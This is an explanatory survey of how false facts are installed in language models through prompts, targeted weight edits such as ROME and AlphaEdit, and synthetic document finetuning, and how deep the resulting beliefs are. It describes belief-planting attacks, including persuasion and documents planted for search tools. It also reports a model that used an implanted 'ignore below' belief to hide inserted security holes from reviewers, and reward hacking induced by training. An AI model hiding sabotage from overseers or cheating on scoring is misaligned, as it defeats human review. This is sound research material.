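# Do False Facts Given in a Prompt and False Facts Edited into the Weights Become Equally Deep Beliefs?

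## What it means to install a false belief through a prompt or through the weights

A large language model is a program that continues text. Danielle Darrieux was a French film actress, so a good model correctly continues "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French". Someone who wants the model to answer "English" instead can put the false statement, or an argument for it, into the text the model reads. They can also change the model itself, either by editing some of its weights (the numbers inside it) or by training it further on text in which Darrieux grew up speaking English.

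Both methods can make the model answer "English", but it is much less clear whether they leave the model in the same condition. The model might repeat the falsehood when a question is close to the original wording and answer "French" everywhere else, or it might treat the falsehood like everything else it learned in training. Researchers use the term belief depth for how far an implanted fact (the falsehood) behaves like genuine knowledge after it displaces the original fact (the truth).

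### Weights and context

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed once training ends, and the model's knowledge "lives" in them, as Barolo puts it in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for non-specialists. The context is the text the model can read during one run: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, any documents a search tool has fetched, and the model's own output so far.

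Weights and context meet in the residual stream. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it keeps a long list of numbers that it passes up through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to the list. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

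where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ the contribution of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens: it copies what is relevant from earlier positions into the current one. The MLP works on one position at a time and adds associations from the weights. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge. Once the stream at the bridge's name represents that bridge strongly enough, an MLP layer adds "in San Francisco" to it, and attention can then carry the location to wherever a later word needs it. (This is an idealisation. Attention layers do some of the recalling too.)

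If a sentence in the context states that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, attention can carry "English" from that sentence to the point where the answer is due. But the MLP layers have not changed, and they can still supply "French" at Darrieux's name. In this simplified picture, both signals may be present in the stream, and the answer depends on which is stronger. A weight change instead alters what the layers themselves contribute to the stream.

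A false fact in a prompt lasts only while it is in the context, because running the model normally doesn't change its weights. Once the context is cleared, the model produces "French" again. A change to the weights affects every later conversation anyone has with that copy of the model, until somebody restores the old file or trains the model again. Text can still persist for months if it is supplied repeatedly, either by a system prompt that precedes every conversation or by searches that keep fetching a false document from a database.

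### The two routes

An input-space attack tries to install a false belief using only text the model reads. The simplest version is a system prompt that states the falsehood. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had one model write twenty system prompts for a falsehood, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best on another model.

Persuasive dialogue is a less direct way to install a false belief through a prompt. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models try to argue each other out of true facts, choosing from eleven tactics drawn from psychology. No tactic worked in every case. Posing as a scholar of European cultural history got OpenAI's GPT-4o to accept that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris rather than Munich, where giving many arguments had failed. Giving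 many arguments worked better for a claim about the official language of an artists' society. The listener answered with the persuasive message still in its context, so a success may reflect belief or mere compliance with the last thing said.

Attackers can also plant documents where a model's search tool will find them, or use optimised strings, which are sequences of tokens that a search algorithm selects because they push the model towards a chosen output. These strings are often gibberish to a human reader.

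A weight-space edit is any change to the parameters made to install a fact. Targeted edits compute a small change to a few weight matrices, meant to replace one fact. Meng and colleagues' ROME is the best-known method, MEMIT extends it to thousands of facts at once, and AlphaEdit is a later refinement. Finetuning continues ordinary training on a small set of new texts. In the Darrieux example from *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024), the training set contains the false sentence, paraphrases of it that the model generated, and some random other facts.

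Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) goes much further in the same direction. Here the training set is a large collection of generated news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, all of which take the implanted fact for granted. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents per fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, and wrote them around a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the falsehood holds. That is a far bigger dose of information than one edited sentence, which is worth remembering whenever an experiment ranks the methods. (Slocum and colleagues did try to even things up, by breaking the long description into single-sentence claims and feeding those to AlphaEdit.)

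The two routes also overlap somewhat. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model on documents about thousands of falsehoods, with each document's falsehood stated before it in a special tag. They aimed to change the weights so that the model would accept any fact later placed in that tag.

### Attack or maintenance?

Much of this research has purposes other than attacks. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces the whole field to the need to correct models as the world changes and their knowledge goes out of date. One way to correct a model is in-context editing, which means stating the new fact in the prompt and asking the model to answer accordingly. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) recommends updating through context instead of editing the weights at all. Safety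 researchers also have benign reasons to change what a model believes. Sutradhar and Roger want a model to believe, for instance, that nobody is testing it, so that a test shows how it would behave in real use.

*Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) gives a cooperative prompt for Darrieux. It opens with worked demonstrations that each pair a "new fact" about someone's mother tongue with a sentence to complete. Some demonstrations apply the new fact to a different wording, and others ask about an unrelated person, whose real mother tongue is unchanged. The prompt ends with the false statement about Darrieux and the sentence to complete.

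A model that writes "English" at the end of that prompt has followed a pattern, as its user wanted, so it has not been successfully deceived. Many experiments on prompting are cooperative in this way, and they measure how well a model can use a fact it has been given. If a model instead sticks with "French" when a stranger pushes it to change its answer, that doesn't prove that models never believe false facts given in a prompt.

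### One false fact, followed through

The Darrieux example comes from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits. Each record names a subject, a relation, the true object and a false one. If a model held the belief about Darrieux deeply, it ought to pass tests like these:

| Requirement | A test | Result if the belief is deep |
|---|---|---|
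| Paraphrase | "Danielle Darrieux, a native speaker of ..." | English |
| Reversal | "Which of these film stars grew up speaking English?", with Darrieux on the list | Darrieux is among those picked |
| Two-step inference | "Is Darrieux's mother tongue a Romance or a Germanic language?" | Germanic |
| Use in a task | A request to plan rehearsals for Darrieux's first play in London | No time set aside for English lessons |
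| Resistance to challenge | "Every biography gives French. Are you sure?" | The model keeps to English |
| Internal resemblance | A truth probe, run while the model processes the false sentence | A reading like the one for facts the model learned as true |

A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect whether a model treats a statement as true, based on the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs).

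Results are not always a clear pass or fail. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) shows what Llama 3, an open model from Meta, wrote about Darrieux after a long series of weight edits. With MEMIT, the output was a string of languages and cities that included "French" dozens of times. With the paper's own method, the model gave her mother tongue as English and added that she was a British actress born in London. Whether or not this is a deep belief, it is at least coherent. But nobody had asked for the London birth, and it does not follow from her mother tongue. Meng and colleagues had noticed the same problem in their own edited models, which guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence.

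### The standard scores

Four scores recur throughout the literature on editing, and the definitions vary enough to matter.

Efficacy measures whether the edit worked on the statement it targeted. In CounterFact it is the share of cases in which the false object is more probable than the true one, so for Darrieux the test is $P(\text{English}) > P(\text{French})$. This test is easy to pass. A model that gave English 4%, French 3% and Spanish 30% would pass, and GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, passes on 22% of the records before any editing. Many papers use a stricter version called reliability, which requires the new answer to be the model's top choice.

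Generalization is the same test on rewordings. CounterFact's rewordings for Darrieux put an irrelevant sentence before the words to complete. One of them puts a remark about an unreleased country album before "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language". A high score shows little more than that the edit isn't tied to one exact string.

Locality, or specificity, measures whether an edit leaves everything else unchanged. CounterFact checks neighbours of the edited fact, such as Montesquieu and Léon Blum, for whom the model should still rate French as more likely than English. Other benchmarks count any output that matches the unedited model's, so a preserved mistake also passes. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found the neighbour test too easy to pass. They reran it with each record's false sentence, such as "The mother tongue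 of Danielle Darrieux is English", in front of every question about a neighbour. For the open model GPT-J with a ROME edit, the share of neighbours passing fell from 79% to 33%. For the unedited GPT-J, it fell from 83% to 63%. The false sentence therefore disturbed the model's answers about other people even without any change to the weights, but the edit made the disturbance much worse.

Portability is the measure that comes closest to depth. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Editing Large Language Models* because paraphrases often change the wording only slightly. It tests whether the new fact holds when a question uses an alias for the subject, whether it holds in reverse, and whether the model can use it in a further step of reasoning. In their example of further reasoning, an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan,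 so the model's answer to where he lived as a student should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor. On GPT-J, ROME scored 99% for reliability on a standard set of questions but only 51% on further reasoning, 46% on reversals and 37% on aliases. Yao and colleagues tested reversals only for suitable relations, such as one-to-one ones. Mother tongue is not one-to-one, since millions of people share English, so the reversal in the table above needs a list of names.

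Portability overlaps with what other researchers call ripple effects, the changes in other facts that follow logically from changing one. Ren and colleagues complain that many studies still leave portability out. A method can therefore have excellent published scores with no evidence about whether its edits produce these changes.

### "Belief" as a working term

Nobody has a test for whether a language model believes things the way a person does, but the experiments don't need one. Sutradhar and Roger explicitly use "believes" to mean "behaves as if it does". This usage has precedent among philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing a belief to a system when doing so reliably predicts its behaviour. Slocum and colleagues cite Dennett among others, and measure belief depth by generality, robustness and internal representation.

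The last of those already goes beyond behaviour, because a model that is playing along with a falsehood can produce the same sentences as one that has absorbed it. A belief can also pass behavioural tests and still fail to do what a belief should. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used SDF to teach a model that reward hacking, meaning cheating on a task's scoring, is acceptable. The model endorsed the idea in direct questions, in related tasks and under adversarial debate. When further training taught it to cheat, it still became broadly misaligned, as if its earlier understanding of cheating had not changed. A prompt instruction conveying the same idea during that further training prevented the misalignment.

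### Four views

Researchers have interpreted this sort of evidence in four ways. Slocum and colleagues argue that training on documents installs beliefs that prompts and targeted edits do not, so how the weights change matters more than whether they change. A second view, more suspicious of targeted edits, likens them to adversarial attacks, because an edit makes a small change that forces the desired output and leaves the rest of the model's knowledge as it was. A third view is that models reason better with facts in the prompt than with facts in the weights, because they can consult the prompt at every step. Finally, some hold that prompts and weight changes differ in degree and not in kind, so that enough of one can have the same effect as the other.

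These views lead to different predictions that can be tested. They differ on whether the model draws the consequences of the false fact, whether it holds to the fact when contradicted or after the prompt is gone, what its activations look like while it asserts the fact, and whether the fact changes its behaviour on tasks that never mention it. In the Darrieux example, the prompt-based view is strongest on the question about Germanic and Romance languages and weakest once someone clears the context.

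## The view that training on documents installs beliefs that prompts and targeted edits do not

The case for this view rests mostly on one experiment. Slocum and colleagues gave a model the same false facts through a persuasive system prompt, the targeted-edit method AlphaEdit, or synthetic document finetuning (SDF), and ran the same tests each time. Only SDF did well on every kind of test, and only for falsehoods that weren't too absurd.

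The experiment supports some parts of the view much better than others, and the details of the set-up show which.

### Making the documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) worked out most of the method in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. It starts from a long description of a false world, called the "universe context". Slocum and colleagues, for example, used the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. The universe context for this claim contains invented details: a name for the effect (Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring), a discoverer (Dr. Elena Marconi, in 2018), an Oxford analysis of 14 million trades, and a Swiss hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23% when it took the effect into account.

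A language model then extracts a list of key facts from the context. For each fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, generates ideas for specific documents of each type, and writes them. Finally, a model criticises and rewrites each document.

Wang and colleagues first reported that this rewriting made the resulting beliefs much stronger, but they issued a correction in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had not been given the universe context, so the drafts sometimes contradicted the story and the rewriting fixed the contradictions. With the bug fixed, rewriting helps only modestly. This suggested that consistency with the story is what matters. Slocum and colleagues later confirmed that documents work better when they are consistent with the story and state it directly, and that realism matters much less. It made no difference whether the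 experts in the documents were famous, fictional or absent.

Each document is about 500 tokens long, so a set of 40,000 comes to roughly 20 million tokens. Generating one set cost about $80.

The researchers take two further precautions to make the model less likely to bring up the subject of the documents where it is irrelevant. They begin each document with a short tag, which they leave out of the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces), so that the model learns to produce this sort of text after the tag. They also mix ordinary web pages into the training data. Without these precautions, models trained on a false story about the drug Relyvrio would sometimes mention it when asked about careers in healthcare policy.

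The training itself uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and learns a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the addition has rank at most $r$ and takes far fewer numbers to specify than $W$. The formula omits a fixed scaling factor. The main experiments used $r = 64$.

### Three methods and 24 falsehoods

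Slocum and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct one false fact at a time. They sorted their 24 facts by how hard they expected each one would be to implant.

| Class | Facts | Example | What the model has to set against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned the April 2025 tariffs within days | Nothing, because the event came after its training data ended |
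| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Enough science to see the problem on inspection |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge that flatly contradicts it |

The researchers picked the best of their twenty system prompts using Context Comparison, a test in which they showed a model the true and false stories side by side and asked which was more likely. For AlphaEdit, they made each clause of the universe context a separate edit.

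Wang and colleagues relied mainly on direct questions, and their strictest measure was a version of the side-by-side test. As a baseline, they pasted the false universe context into the system prompt, which worked as well as SDF or better for plausible facts. Direct questions therefore couldn't show that training on documents did anything that prompting didn't. The three-part measure of belief depth (generality, robustness and internal representation) is an attempt to find tests that can detect a difference.

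### Using the fact

Generality means whether the model uses the fact when nobody asks about it. One of the egregious falsehoods is that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. A downstream task might be to write code for a smart oven. A question about causal implications might be about safety rules in commercial bakeries, where hotter ovens would matter. A Fermi estimate, meaning a rough calculation from a chain of guesses, might be about what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner.

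Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false story or the true one, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers. Prompted models and SDF models both used the false facts at high rates, except the egregious ones. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not use the false facts.

The published transcripts show that prompting and SDF had similar effects. In one, a university committee member asks whether a finance degree should require psychology courses. The prompted model and the SDF model both recommend the courses and cite Dr. Marconi, the brain scans and the Swiss hedge fund in nearly the same words. The AlphaEdit model gives arguments for and against the requirement and never mentions the Fibonacci effect.

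Another transcript gives slightly weaker support for prompting. The models estimate the yearly tuition revenue of programmes in the northeastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The SDF model treats the Fibonacci effect as a reason for such programmes to multiply, and arrives at $66 million. The prompted model also mentions the effect, but its total is $23 million, practically the same as the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which doesn't mention it. One example proves little, since estimates like these vary a lot. But the judge was told to look for specific false details in the answer, so a response could count as a success even if the falsehood didn't affect the calculation.

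A second reason to discount the prompt's success somewhat comes from Sutradhar and Roger, who tested a much smaller model. They found that when an ordinary model's answer uses a false fact from its prompt, the answer almost always cites the prompt as the source. An answer with the phrase "according to the information provided" uses the fact without asserting that it is true.

Even so, generality doesn't separate the two routes. A good prompt came close to 40,000 documents, while a change to the weights made by AlphaEdit did badly. (Nor do high scores here guarantee that a belief reaches everywhere it should, as Jose and Stastny found with reward hacking.)

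### Holding on to it

Prompting and SDF differ in how robust the resulting beliefs are. The simplest test added a warning to the system prompt that recent finetuning had taught the model something false, along with a request to answer from common sense and first principles. This barely changed the SDF models' answers, whereas the prompted models went back to the truth much more often.

In the Kansas vote, for example, about 59% of voters rejected the amendment, but in the false story it passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed "according to verified information". The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both correctly answered that it had failed.

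In another test, the researchers showed a model an answer containing the falsehood, explained that a different model with some false beliefs had written it, and asked what was wrong. The prompted model found the error at once. The SDF model gave a muddled objection about whether courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban, then confirmed that the amendment had passed. SDF models typically missed the planted falsehood unless it was one of the least plausible.

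The debates ran for four turns, with Claude 4 Sonnet arguing against the false fact. SDF models mostly kept their position and often tried to persuade their opponent with details from the universe context. Prompted models often backed down. In the Kansas debate, the prompted model ended by apologising for an inconsistent narrative, though it never fully conceded that the amendment had failed.

In the published debate with the SDF model, however, the opponent argues at length that a four-point margin is too thin for such sweeping legal consequences, and never mentions the real result. The SDF model is resisting a fairly weak argument about plausibility.

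Evidence has a much larger effect than argument. When Slocum and colleagues staged a conversation in which the model appears to run a web search that returns the true story, belief in the implanted fact fell substantially. When they gave the unedited Llama a search result containing the false story, for most types of fact it moved towards the falsehood about as far as the SDF models had moved towards the truth. They suggest that models defer to authoritative text in the context, whether it is true or false. That seems right, and it makes the result less damaging to SDF than it first appears, since the standard was to behave like genuine knowledge, and the model's genuine knowledge also gives way to such text. But it does mean that the implanted beliefs are robust to doubt and argument, and not to a search result that contradicts them.

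Longer reasoning did little to weaken belief in the false facts. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the facts, then prompted it to think in up to thirty steps, to imagine thinking for a full working day, or to use an exact number of tokens. None of these methods consistently lowered belief, and the model changed sides mid-reasoning at most about 10% of the time. In one transcript, the reasoning includes the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still ends with 450°F. The test included only SDF models, so it doesn't show how prompting would have fared. The longest reasoning was also only about 1,200 tokens, which is short for current reasoning models. Beyond that length, the model repeated itself.

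### Reading the model's activations

A model could pass all these tests while still representing the falsehood as false. Truth probes are meant to detect this. The ordinary kind takes the activations $h$ at the last token of a statement and computes

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ so that true statements score high and false ones low. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs at layer 35 on 200 statements about simple matters, such as whether Líneas Aéreas La Urraca was an airline company or belonged to some other category. No implanted fact appeared among them.

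They then ran the probe on multiple-choice questions about the implanted facts. For gravity, one version of the text ends by choosing the inverse square law and another the inverse cube law. The implanted fact passes only if the probe rates the cube answer true and the square answer false. Prompting and SDF both did well by this measure, again except on the egregious facts. Wang and colleagues had found the same for SDF with a simpler probe, whose direction was the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

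The success of prompting is a little surprising if prompts leave beliefs untouched. One clue is that adding the warning about false finetuning to the system prompt lowered the probe's readings more for prompted facts than for SDF facts. So the probe's reading of a prompted fact depends heavily on what else is in the context, as the model's answers do.

The adversarial probe is a much stricter test than an ordinary probe. An ordinary probe checks whether an implanted falsehood looks true along a direction learned from unrelated facts. As Slocum and colleagues explain in a shorter account of the work, an adversarial probe trains on implanted facts as well as ordinary ones, all labeled by whether they are actually true. It can therefore search for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths.

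The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising the topic. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. The only facts implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) that they missed were all of those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it.

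An adversarial probe might pick out an implanted fact even if the model believes it, because documents written by a language model have statistical quirks that could leave traces for the probe to detect. To control for this, the researchers also implanted true facts by the same method. A probe that detected only synthetic training would wrongly flag those too. When the researchers removed the true facts from the probe's training data, it caught more of the falsehoods about events before the cutoff, which suggests that SDF does leave such traces.

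The control doesn't remove every quirk. To see what one of these probes had learned, the researchers broke its direction down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features. Some features responded to conspiracy theories and false claims, as one would hope, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, probably because they kept presenting the false fact as unexpected but true. A probe could use this difference to detect a falsehood whether or not the model doubted it.

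The implanted facts that the adversarial probes most reliably misclassified concern events after the cutoff, about which the model had no true belief to displace. Learning a falsehood about an unfamiliar event is much easier than replacing something known. The facts from before the cutoff are better evidence that SDF can replace an original fact with an implanted one, but there are only three.

### Why absurd facts stay brittle

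Plausibility affects all of these results. A model trained to believe in the inverse cube law will use it to solve a physics problem, but will correctly identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text. In the side-by-side comparison of the two stories, neither prompting nor SDF did well on egregious facts. Wang and colleagues found that scores on this test fell steadily with each less plausible category of fact.

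The probability that the unedited model gives to the false option in multiple-choice questions is a fair predictor of how well SDF will work. Slocum and colleagues found that it explained about 60% of the variation across facts on most of their measures ($r^2$ near 0.6). The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility on a scale predicted less well.

More data helps with the hard cases, up to a point. Belief in the false facts typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, scores on direct questions were high for the more plausible facts, while scores for the egregious ones kept rising with more documents. The variety of documents also mattered. With the amount of training held fixed, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced belief in one egregious falsehood, that human reviewers skip any code marked with an "ignore below" comment, from 80%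 to 50%.

Adding a warning to the documents also weakened belief only in egregious facts. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. Models trained on these documents still believed the more plausible facts about as strongly as without the notice, even though they could easily tell, when asked, that the documents weren't trustworthy. Repeating the falsehood in the system prompt of an SDF model significantly lowered belief in egregious facts.

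An absurd fact can still affect what a model does. Wang and colleagues implanted the falsehood about "ignore" comments in a model they had instructed to insert security holes in code. The model sometimes used the comments to hide its work, even though it almost always identified the claim as false on the side-by-side test. But a system prompt containing the false fact produced the same behaviour, and the researchers called SDF "overkill" for this purpose.

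This pattern fits the general point in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that whether a belief stays stable across contexts probably depends mostly on its content and less on where it came from. The paper also warns that SDF beliefs might still be role-play. On the evidence here, the gap between plausible and absurd facts under SDF is at least as striking as the gap between SDF and a prompt.

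### Was the comparison fair to the losers?

AlphaEdit performed worst. It makes edits such as changing the capital of France from Paris to Rome. It treats a weight matrix as a sort of lookup table, with the activations at the end of the subject's name as the key and the new object as the value. The Fibonacci story and the Kansas vote don't fit that form. If an edit reads only "The amendment passed by 52%-48%", nothing connects it to Kansas. If the edit includes the missing context, the activations at the subject carry information about all the earlier words, so the new value attaches to a noisy key.

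Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tried to get around it by refining the phrasing and generating many rewrites of each claim, in case AlphaEdit needed more data. The extra rewrites brought no consistent improvement. That is decent evidence that many one-sentence edits don't add up to a coherent story, but it doesn't show how deep a belief a single well-formed edit creates, such as one to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. Yao and colleagues' portability scores are better evidence on that, since they come from the kind of edits these methods were built for.

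The prompts were a serious attempt at persuasion, but the researchers didn't search for token strings that would maximise belief or adapt the argument as the conversation went on. They also tried simulating twenty earlier exchanges, eight of which assumed the false fact was true, and pasting in the raw universe context. The best of the twenty written prompts worked better than both.

A more serious objection is that the main comparison relied on system prompts. In the paper's appendix, which compares ways of putting a story into the context, a system prompt moved models least, a web search result moved them most, and users' claims fell in between. A falsehood that a model had apparently found through a search might have held up better in the debates, and planting documents for a search tool to find is a realistic form of attack.

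The robustness tests also work a little differently for the two routes. Asking a prompted model to answer from what it really believes amounts to telling it to disregard another instruction, so a model that complies hasn't necessarily changed its beliefs. Still, the tests do show that a prompted falsehood leaves the original fact in place, which is expected because a prompt doesn't change the weights.

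Training on documents also gave the model far more text than any prompt could hold. Even the smallest sets of documents that produced noticeable belief contained a million tokens or more, while Llama 3.3 can read about 128,000 at once.

### Is it the weights or the breadth of the data?

AlphaEdit changes the weights but fails to install deep beliefs, so changing the weights can't be enough. The experiment's appendices help narrow down what else makes SDF work.

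The most useful test kept the number of texts at 40,000 and varied only how different they were from one another. The least varied set contained only paraphrases of the universe context, while the most varied set came from many different prompts for generating documents. Variety made little difference on direct questions, but the more varied sets did much better on tests of whether the model had connected the fact to the rest of its knowledge. This is compatible with an earlier, smaller test by Wang and colleagues, in which a million tokens of paraphrase worked about as well as a million tokens of documents. They measured this with a side-by-side comparison, which is also a direct question about the fact.

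So a model trained in the ordinary way on paraphrases alone can learn to assert a falsehood and still use it poorly. A plausible explanation is that each kind of document makes the model predict the fact's consequences in a new setting, which paraphrases don't require. A recipe for frozen butter and a memo about oven repairs share little except the false temperature and the world it implies, so the easiest way to predict both is to learn that world.

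The size of the weight change seems to matter less. With $r = 1$, LoRA's addition to a weight matrix has the lowest possible rank. One pass through the documents at this setting gave poor results, but ten passes restored strong belief. AlphaEdit therefore probably doesn't struggle only because its changes are too small. It computes them from isolated sentences, whereas even the rank-1 LoRA update was trained on thousands of documents.

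In another experiment, training on a large amount of text still produced no belief. The researchers trained a model on synthetic chats that took the false story for granted, but each chat began with a system prompt that labelled the story false and instructed the model to pretend it was true. When they tested the model without the system prompt, it answered truthfully. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role and left its ordinary beliefs alone. Training on documents that merely carried a warning label, by contrast, did produce belief in most of the false facts.

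Larger models don't seem to resist SDF. Across the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, belief in the implanted facts stayed level or rose with size. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested. That model had to be trained on chats because OpenAI offered no way to train it on plain documents. One suggested reason for the trend is that larger models generalise better from a given amount of training. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not continue.

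Model size may also affect how cleanly a belief spreads. *What happens when you train models on false facts* probes beliefs related to an implanted one. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the related beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but so did control beliefs that should have stayed the same. In a model with 8 billion, the controls mostly held steady, but the related beliefs didn't always shift strongly. Wide spread is therefore not a reliable sign of depth, since some of it may be damage. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* calls measurement the core problem of the field, because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that can be checked.

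Together, the appendices suggest that varied, consistent training data can make a plausible falsehood hold up under doubt, where a system prompt can't. This is a narrower claim than "weights beat prompts". Variety explains much of how far SDF beliefs reach, but the experiment on variety tested direct answers and integration, so it doesn't show whether variety also makes the beliefs resistant. Separating the effect of training from the effect of the data would require putting the same varied documents in a long prompt and in training, then running identical tests. Slocum and colleagues did not make this comparison. The closest so far is Sutradhar and Roger's model with the special tag, which still gave way under push-back more often than models trained on the one fact.

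## The view that a targeted weight edit works like an adversarial attack

Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on long stories, but its designers built it for single facts. On a fact like Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, targeted edits score very well on the usual measures, and nearly every edited model completes a sentence about it with the false answer "English". Researchers who liken edits to adversarial attacks think this success overstates what the edits achieve. How far they are right depends on what an edit changes in the model.

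### Finding the place to edit

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) grew out of an experiment called causal tracing. Meng and colleagues ran a model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and recorded every activation. They ran it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model's answer wrong. Then they repeated the noisy run with one recorded activation put back, at one token and one layer, to measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" this restored.

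Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at the last token of the subject's name around layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect came from the MLP layers (6.6 points at their peak, against 1.6 for attention). Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

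This doesn't mean that the fact is stored in one layer. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) cites later evidence that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layers to edit.

### Writing the new fact

An MLP layer has two matrices with a simple nonlinear step between them. ROME treats the second matrix, $W$, as a lookup table. The activations that enter it are a key $k$, and the output $Wk$ is the value stored under that key. At Darrieux's name, the key roughly means "this is Danielle Darrieux", and the value is what the layer adds about her.

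ROME needs a key $k_*$ for her and a new value $v_*$. To get the key, it runs the model on about fifty short random texts that each end in her name and averages the activations at the last token.

It finds the value by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train networks. The value is a vector that replaces the layer's real output at the name, chosen to make "English" as probable as possible after "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". The objective also penalises any change in how the model continues "Danielle Darrieux is a", so that the model still describes her as an actress.

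No weights have changed yet. The last step is to change $W$ so that $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. This has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Here $C$ is the covariance of keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. It makes the change smaller along directions that many keys share. The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

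MEMIT computes changes of this kind for many facts at once and spreads them over several layers. AlphaEdit adds a projection that protects other knowledge. It takes a sample of keys $K_0$ whose values should stay the same and multiplies the change by a matrix $P$ for which $PK_0 \approx 0$, so the protected keys still retrieve what they did before. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, used 100,000 Wikipedia facts for this sample.

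### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each, and that $W$ and $C$ are both the identity matrix, so every key retrieves itself. Let Darrieux's key be $k = (1,0)$. It retrieves $(1,0)$, which can stand for "French", and the edit should make it retrieve $v = (0,1)$, "English". The update is then just $(v - Wk)k^T$:

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

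Darrieux's key now retrieves $(0,1)$, as intended. A nearby key, $(0.6, 0.8)$, used to retrieve itself and now retrieves $(0, 1.4)$, which has no "French" component and 0.6 more "English". The key $(0,1)$, which is at right angles to Darrieux's, still retrieves $(0,1)$.

For any key $q$, the general rule is

$$\hat{W}q = Wq + s(q)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(q) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} q}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

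So the edit adds the same push everywhere, scaled by how closely the current key resembles the edited one. The calculation gives the same result whether $(0.6, 0.8)$ is the key for another name for Darrieux, which should get the push, or for another French film star, who should not.

AlphaEdit could protect that film star. In two dimensions, it would have to change the update's row from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -0.75)$, which gives 1 for Darrieux's key and 0 for the protected one. But the new row gives 1.2 for the key $(0.6, -0.8)$, compared with 0.6 under ROME. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leave much more room for such adjustments, but the projection still protects only directions that the sample covers.

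### Names, paraphrases and neighbours

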